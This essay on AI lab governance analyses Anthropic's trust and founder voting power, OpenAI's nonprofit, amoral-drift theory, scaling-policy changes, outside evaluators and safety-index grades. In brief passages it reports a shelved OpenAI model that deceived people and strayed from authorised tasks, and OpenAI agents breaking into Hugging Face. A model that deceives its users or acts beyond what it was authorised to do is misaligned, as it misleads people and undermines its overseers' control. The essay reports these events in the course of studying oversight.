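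Delaware law also gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would weaken its rights. The trustees could use their single share to protect the trust's powers this way, and the founders could likewise protect theirs. But Delaware courts have allowed companies to rewrite a charter through a merger without that separate vote, unless the charter forbids it. A merger also needs the board's approval, so this exception matters most when the trust lacks a majority on the board.

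An amendment to the company's mission might not weaken the rights of Class T. If the chief executive could still break ties, the founders' side could propose new wording while a trust seat was empty and then approve it with the founders' share. Other voting rules in the charter, or the employees' Class E votes, might prevent this. The trustees can easily protect themselves by keeping their seats full.

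### Whether stockholders can end the trust

Stockholders very probably still have the power to end the trust now that Anthropic is listed, which worried early critics. Anthropic's October filing described the structure that would apply once the company was public, and TechCrunch reports that the trust continues until 85% of common stockholders vote to end it. The trust can also dissolve itself with the board's approval. Lichtenberg writes that the trust's share has no expiration date, which is consistent with both ways of ending the trust.

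An 85% threshold means anyone with more than 15% of the relevant votes can block the attempt. The founders' power depends on which votes are relevant, and that is less clear.

Anthropic had about 18 billion shares at its listing value. If only Class A stock counts, roughly 12 billion of them could vote, after subtracting the stakes of Amazon, Google and the charitable fund. The founders' 1.7 billion shares would then be about 14% of the vote. They would need only a few allies, such as early employees, to save the trust, but they would have far too few votes to end it by themselves.

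If the Class F share instead counted with its usual 50.1%, the founders would have about 57% of the total vote, including their Class A stock. They could block any attempt to end the trust without anyone else's support. To end it, they would need 28 of the remaining 43 percentage points, or about 65% of everyone else's votes.

| Which votes count | Founders' part | Can they block? | Can they end the trust? |
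|---|---|---|---|
| Class A only | About 14% | Almost, and easily with a few allies | Not without nearly all other stockholders |
| Class A and Class F | About 57% | Yes | With about 65% of the other votes |

If Class N stock counted too, Amazon and Google could together block the vote with their 28% of the equity.

The founders' position will weaken over time if only Class A shares count, because they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave them with less than 3% of today's Class A votes. But 85% is hard to reach even if the founders don't oppose it. If the rule requires 85% of all shares rather than of votes cast, small investors who don't vote have the same effect as those who vote to keep the trust.

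Fried and Reiter call this kind of power a kill switch. In a paper reported by Fortune (2026), they judge Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's because it gives investors some escape from guardians who do serious damage. The early critics saw the same escape as the trust's main weakness.

With a threshold of 85%, both sides probably give too much weight to the stockholders' power to overrule the trust. Investors would find it very hard to organise such a vote during a five-day crisis like OpenAI's, and that difficulty also gives trustees little cause to fear a vote when they refuse one profitable release. The power might matter if years of bad decisions had turned nearly every stockholder against the trust, and it would be reasonable for stockholders to have it then.

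### What the trust has done

The trustees have filled board seats slowly.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The trust elects its first director, Jay Kreps, a software company's chief executive |
| May 2025 | It elects Reed Hastings |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the board |
| April 14, 2026 | The trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, which gives its appointees a majority |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns |
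| Late October 2026 | The trust has not replaced him |

Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, and loops worked it out by elimination. Making appointments is the main power of the public's supposed representatives, so it is odd that the public has to infer how they have used it.

In 2024 Time reported that the trust would gain the right to elect a second director that July and a third in November. The second joined the board ten months after the trustees could have chosen one, and trust-elected directors became a majority about seventeen months after the trustees were first entitled to elect one. Anthropic had promised a trust-elected majority by September 2027, so it was early by that measure, though the business ethicist Kingston says it "kinda" kept the promise.

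The trust's board majority lasted less than seven weeks. After Kreps left, apparently because of a conflict of interest, the trust's directors and the other directors had three seats each for at least five months. During that time, Anthropic prepared the largest stock offering on record, including the new share that gave the founders 50.1% of the vote. The trustees may well have supported that share as protection against investors, and nobody has shown that they opposed it. But if they negotiated its terms, they did so without the board majority that was meant to give them their strength.

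Two of the trust's first five trustees had left by April 2024: Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Neil Shah is the only original trustee who remains.

Four of the five positions were filled when Anthropic filed to go public. Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on security.

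Anthropic says the four trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of them is mainly known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the directors it has chosen fit that description, because they have spent their careers running large organisations.

This criticism is fair, but such people may be harder for a chief executive to push around than researchers would be. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, whose independence from politicians depends on custom as well as law. Stubbs can probably follow a technical argument about a model's dangers, even if he has not spent years on the subject. A director who has run Novartis knows how executives present safety data when they want a product approved. More importantly, the trustees need someone who can tell them which questions to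 ask about a model, and one AI safety specialist in the fifth seat could do that.

There is no public case of the trustees, or the directors they elected, overruling Anthropic's management. This is weak evidence that they have no influence, because executives might drop a plan after a private objection. But OpenAI's safety committee formally requested two delays, and the trust has no comparable public record, so outsiders have to judge it almost entirely by its powers and appointments.

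### Whether anyone dominates

Defenders of Anthropic's structure can make a good case that nobody controls the company. The founders cannot choose most of the board, and the trust cannot pass a resolution that needs a general stockholder vote. Employees can settle a dispute over one director, but they don't run the company. Hansmann's objection to mixed ownership is also weaker here, because the main parties are seven founders and a trust with five seats, few enough people to meet and bargain.

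Investors also accepted the bargain. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They closed the next day at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price, according to Zinner. Buyers of Class A stock may benefit from the trust, because it is the only body that could replace a founder who ran the company badly.

The critics' best reply is that the founders have several kinds of power at once. They manage the company, control what most directors hear about it, elect three directors and decide most stockholder votes. They also chose the first trustees. Many employees joined because they admired the founders, and these employees' wealth depends on the same stock. In a dispute, the trustees would need all four of the trust's directors to vote together, while the founders would need only one of the four to side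 with them, or a well-timed vacancy.

Anthropic's formal rules do divide control, as its defenders say, but the critics are more persuasive about how the arrangement has worked so far. The trustees' power to outvote management 4–3 is of very little use when they have only three directors, and they left themselves with three during the months when Anthropic was rewriting its rules. A full set of trustees, a replacement for Kreps and a rule that the board must approve major releases would shift the balance considerably, and none of these changes needs the consent of public stockholders.

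Pressure on the arrangement may grow even though investors have few votes. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. A falling share price would make new capital more expensive and hurt the employees who may have to vote on the designated director, but the trustees would not personally bear either loss.

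Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The founders' 50.1% of the vote would then disappear, and public stockholders would elect the other three directors. The founders' votes would no longer protect the trustees and stockholders from each other. The trustees would also need to know much more about AI than their predecessors have had to show.

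## Whether a change of controller changes a lab's conduct

Anthropic's trust, founders and employees can block one another in many ways, and OpenAI's nonprofit has strong powers over its company. These arrangements matter little if every lab would release similar models at about the same time whoever controlled it. That could well be true when labs are racing one another, particularly when the worst harms fall on people who have no contract with any lab.

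### Harm that no price reflects

People who do business with a lab can respond to bad treatment by charging it more or paying it less. But a patient who misses an operation because criminals used the lab's model to attack her hospital has no price to adjust. The lab's owners bear her loss only if a court or a government makes them pay for it.

Giving control of the lab to employees or users doesn't prevent harm to outsiders, because employees and users don't have to pay for that harm either. Outsiders depend on the law or the controller's conscience unless the owners are among those harmed, as diversified funds partly are.

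Competition can make conscience less useful. In the earlier example of a risky release, the owners expected to gain $4.9 billion and the victims to lose $15 billion. Suppose that if the lab holds back, there is a chance r that a rival will release an equally dangerous model instead. Holding back then saves the victims only 15(1 − r). A controller who counts a stranger's dollar the same as an owner's should hold back only if

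15(1 − r) > 4.9, which means r < 0.67

If r is below about two thirds, such a controller would hold the model back, while one who cared only about profit would release it. Above two thirds, both would release it, so replacing one with the other would change nothing. If the rival's model were twice as dangerous, holding back would make the victims worse off once r passed one half.

Much of the disagreement about whether control matters is therefore about the value of r. Nobody can measure r well, and executives who want to release a model have a reason to estimate it high.

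### How decent owners get an amoral company

Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift applies even when shareholders aren't greedy. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that the theory starts with a bidder who offers to buy a "clean" company at a premium and make it more profitable by making it "dirty". Each shareholder weighs the premium against the harm, but counts the harm only to the extent that her own decision affects the outcome.

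Suppose a shareholder would earn $2,000 from the bid but would give up $5,000 to avoid being responsible for the harm. She would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But if her vote had only one chance in 1,000 of deciding the outcome, she would count the harm as a loss of $5 and sell. Thousands of shareholders could reason this way and sell a company that each of them would have kept clean. Directors who expect this may make the company dirty first to keep their jobs.

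A hostile bidder could not take over the leading American labs, because founders or guardians have enough votes to block a sale. A founder with a majority also knows that his vote decides the outcome. Hart and Zingales themselves suggest unequal voting rights and foundation-style boards to founders who want to keep a company clean.

But a lab that gives up profit can fall behind its rivals even if no one takes it over. It has less to spend on chips, its stock is worth less to the engineers it wants to hire, and its rivals may soon have better models. Employees and suppliers with large equity stakes, whom *Amoral Drift* calls "superstakeholders", would also keep pressing a new controller to pursue profit.

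The chapter considers ways to reduce their control. A lab could pay staff in shares whose number depends on its safety record, but these awards usually run for three years and some dangers may take much longer to appear. It could instead pay them in cash and borrow the money on unusual terms. One kind of loan doesn't have to be repaid if the company meets its social goals. Another carries low interest but turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's shares. It is hard to find enough lenders who care about the mission, especially for a lab that needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

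### Room for restraint

Some labs can survive falling behind their competitors for a while. Google and Meta pay for AI out of very profitable advertising businesses, and public shareholders can't outvote the companies' founders. If high profits and patient controlling owners were enough to make a lab cautious, these two should be among the most cautious.

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly for fear of what it might say. In February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced a public chatbot built on LaMDA. Page and Brin controlled the company throughout, but once OpenAI had released its model, Google could no longer keep such chatbots from the public by holding back its own.

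Labs could also agree to slow down together, which would bring r close to zero. Anthropic's chief executive called for this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that labs must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, agreed within hours.

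Who controls the labs could decide whether such an agreement lasts. In the example, a controller who gives strangers equal weight would hold back if sure the rival would too, but release if sure it wouldn't. Two labs with such controllers could keep an agreement without an enforcer, as long as each could see what the other was doing. If both labs ignored strangers, each would gain $4.9 billion by breaking it. So a change of controller might make no difference in an open race but matter a lot once the labs had an agreement.

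*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the two labs' agreement a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Trent, a sceptic, suspects that a slower frontier would protect the leading labs from challengers, in which case they lose little by supporting it. Earlier that summer, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had examined similar statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each would slow down only if well-resourced labs in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

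### Anthropic's pause commitment

From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and release if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

The commitment always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was unconditional.

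Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason that matches the argument about r. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it reasons, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new promises follow the same logic:

- If Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
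- If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them.
- In a close race with a careless rival, it promises no delay, though a later version makes clear that it may still choose to pause.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as abandoning commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise them, though he concedes that it was easy to think otherwise. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. Williams and Freund still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

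The trust had little formal power over the decision. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trustees. The trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until seven weeks after the decision. There is no public record of what the trustees advised, so they may have resisted the change, accepted it or welcomed it.

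The new policy did give the trustees one direct power. Normally the chief executive and the responsible officer approve each risk report, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks it can go on developing and releasing its models. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The trustees would then in effect judge whether management's estimate of r was honest. In April 2026, Anthropic also let them request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

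These powers are less secure than the trust's right to elect directors, because the board can amend the policy after consulting the trustees. By July 2026, Anthropic was on version 3.4 of the policy, the fifth version in less than five months.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The labs that did so were controlled by a trust, a nonprofit and two sets of founders, so competition may have mattered more than who was in control. Semafor reports that Amodei and Hassabis both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

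### A shelved model and resident inspectors

OpenAI's most visible act of restraint came seven months after Anthropic's change. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

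Shelving the model was a real sacrifice for a company whose revenue had stopped growing, though OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The nonprofit's safety committee, which Paul Christiano had joined less than three weeks earlier, may have been responsible, but there is no public report that it forced the decision or that Altman opposed it. An ordinary board might also have shelved the model, because OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, two attorneys general were watching it, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

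Both labs then let in outside evaluators on unusually generous terms. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

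Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear not to have announced anything comparable, which is one of the clearer differences between labs with guardians and labs without them. But again, nobody has shown that the guardians asked for embedded evaluators. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require them everywhere, so Anthropic's management may have wanted them for its own reasons. OpenAI may have followed because a rival had moved first.

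### Nine labs, graded

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the most detailed comparison of labs' conduct. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, such as dangerous-capability tests, whistleblower protection and military use. They graded against absolute standards, chose their own weights and explained their grades. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

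One of the 37 indicators is the company's structure, so Anthropic could get a better grade for having a trust even if the trust changed nothing. The last column avoids this by averaging the published grades for the five areas other than governance.

| Lab | Who controls it | Overall score | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | 2.66 | 2.46 |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | 2.28 | 2.12 |
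| Google DeepMind | Parent company's founders | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Meta | Founder | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | No nonprofit or trust | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No nonprofit or trust | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | Founder | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | Founder | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | No nonprofit or trust | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The two labs with guardians rank first and second either way. A random ranking of the nine labs would put them there one time in 36, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

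But the founder-controlled labs differ far more from one another than the best of them differs from OpenAI. Google DeepMind scored 0.27 below OpenAI and 1.54 above DeepSeek. It had extended its safety framework to cover manipulation and misaligned models, though the reviewers couldn't tell which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta had published a more detailed framework and paid outsiders to find flaws that might lead to catastrophe, but it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a danger threshold to a decision about release. DeepSeek had published no safety framework.

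Ratings also changed while control stayed the same. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth under Zuckerberg, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh under Musk. A founder with enough votes can make a lab more or less careful, depending on the founder, so founder control alone is a very weak predictor of a lab's conduct.

The list has no clear case of control by ordinary investors. Alibaba comes closest because its shares are widely held, but a partnership of its senior managers can nominate most of its directors. Its low score is also weak evidence about investors elsewhere, since the reviewers thought it largely reflected Chinese regulation.

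The index measures disclosure as well as conduct, and a lab can disclose a lot and still release a dangerous model. Information about corporate structure also goes out of date. The institute's 2025 comparison still listed xAI as a benefit corporation more than a year after it had dropped that status. Artificial Analysis' narrower index, *Toward a safer future* (December 2026), avoids some of these problems by testing how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, but it can't show whether a lab would give up a profitable release.

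### Founders who choose their own restraints

The people who set up trusts and nonprofits for AI labs were already worried about AI, so their labs' caution might come from that worry rather than from the structure. OpenAI and Anthropic are also not independent examples, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

Google DeepMind is a rough check. Its founders had similar worries but failed to get independence from Google, and the lab still ranks just behind the two that have guardians, as one would expect if beliefs explain most of the ranking. If so, guardians add at most the remaining gap of 0.27 to 0.65 points. But Google is also richer than the other two and has more to lose from a scandal, which could have raised the lab's score and hidden some of the effect of structure.

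Market position, regulation and public incidents also affect a lab's conduct, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of who controls it. A lab that sells mainly to banks gains more from a reputation for safety than one that sells a provocative chatbot. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after an embarrassing security failure, but such a failure might have led any owner to do the same.

Outsiders also rarely learn who made a decision, and the controllers themselves may not know enough to make it. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's board relied for information on the internal group that assesses dangerous models, but the company's leadership appointed that group. The group's members rotated every year and had no protection against removal. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments and that the group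 have its own funding, much as the Federal Reserve does. Without changes like these, a lab could change controllers and still make decisions the same way.

### Law as the common restraint

Anthropic partly agrees with people who think only law can restrain every lab. Its policy says that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. A law solves the problem of r directly, because a lab that holds back knows that its rivals must do so too. *Amoral Drift* likewise concludes that citizens who take the dangers seriously shouldn't leave them to private arrangements. In June 2026, the US government restricted new models at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's nonprofit made any visible difference (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*).

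Law has also changed the conduct of labs that nobody else could influence. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks, as did the three leading labs. But Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a lasting replacement.

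The other view is that controllers decide how much effect a law has in practice. With the same deadlines approaching, Anthropic committed to outside audits, while xAI published thresholds that don't trigger any action. Controllers also decide whether a lab lobbies for or against strict rules. The Future of Life Institute says that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI make reassuring public statements that don't match their positions on legislation.

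Laws can even draw on policies that labs wrote for themselves. Williams and Freund write that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like the one Anthropic published in 2023, and that these frameworks became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. If so, one lab's voluntary decision now helps to bind its rivals. This supports the view that controllers matter, but the controllers at the time were Anthropic's founders, and the trust had not yet elected a director.

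I find the second view more persuasive about what labs publish and whom they give access to, because labs under the same pressures have behaved quite differently. But four labs with different controllers have all backed away from pausing unilaterally, so I find the first view more persuasive on that question.

### Evidence that could separate them

The most telling event would be Anthropic's trustees refusing to approve a risk report that management had already signed. Suppose Anthropic then held the model back for six months and lost customers, even though the law allowed its release and a rival had released something similar. That would show that a controller can change a lab's conduct in a close race, contrary to the argument about r. It would show the same thing if OpenAI's safety committee imposed an equally costly delay over Altman's written objection. If the trustees instead approved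 every such report for years, including ones that outside reviewers had criticised, it would be hard to argue that the trust restrained Anthropic in a race.

Outsiders could also compare how labs respond to an event that affects them all at once. For example, if researchers found a way to defeat every lab's safeguards, outsiders could see which labs withdrew their models before any government told them to.

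New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will provide a slower test by requiring large developers to report serious safety incidents. If Meta and xAI come to report them as fully as Anthropic does, the law is probably the main influence on their reporting. If the gap persists for years under identical rules, the cause must lie inside the labs, though it could be their culture, their business or their controllers.

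A change of control at one lab would allow a better comparison. Suppose Anthropic's founders lost their votes, and its average wait between finishing a model and releasing it then rose from 40 days to 70. If its rivals' average wait rose from 35 days to 60 over the same period, only 5 of the 30 extra days could be attributed to the change of control. Labs don't publish these waits or the names of the people who asked for each delay. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could probably report both without revealing secrets.
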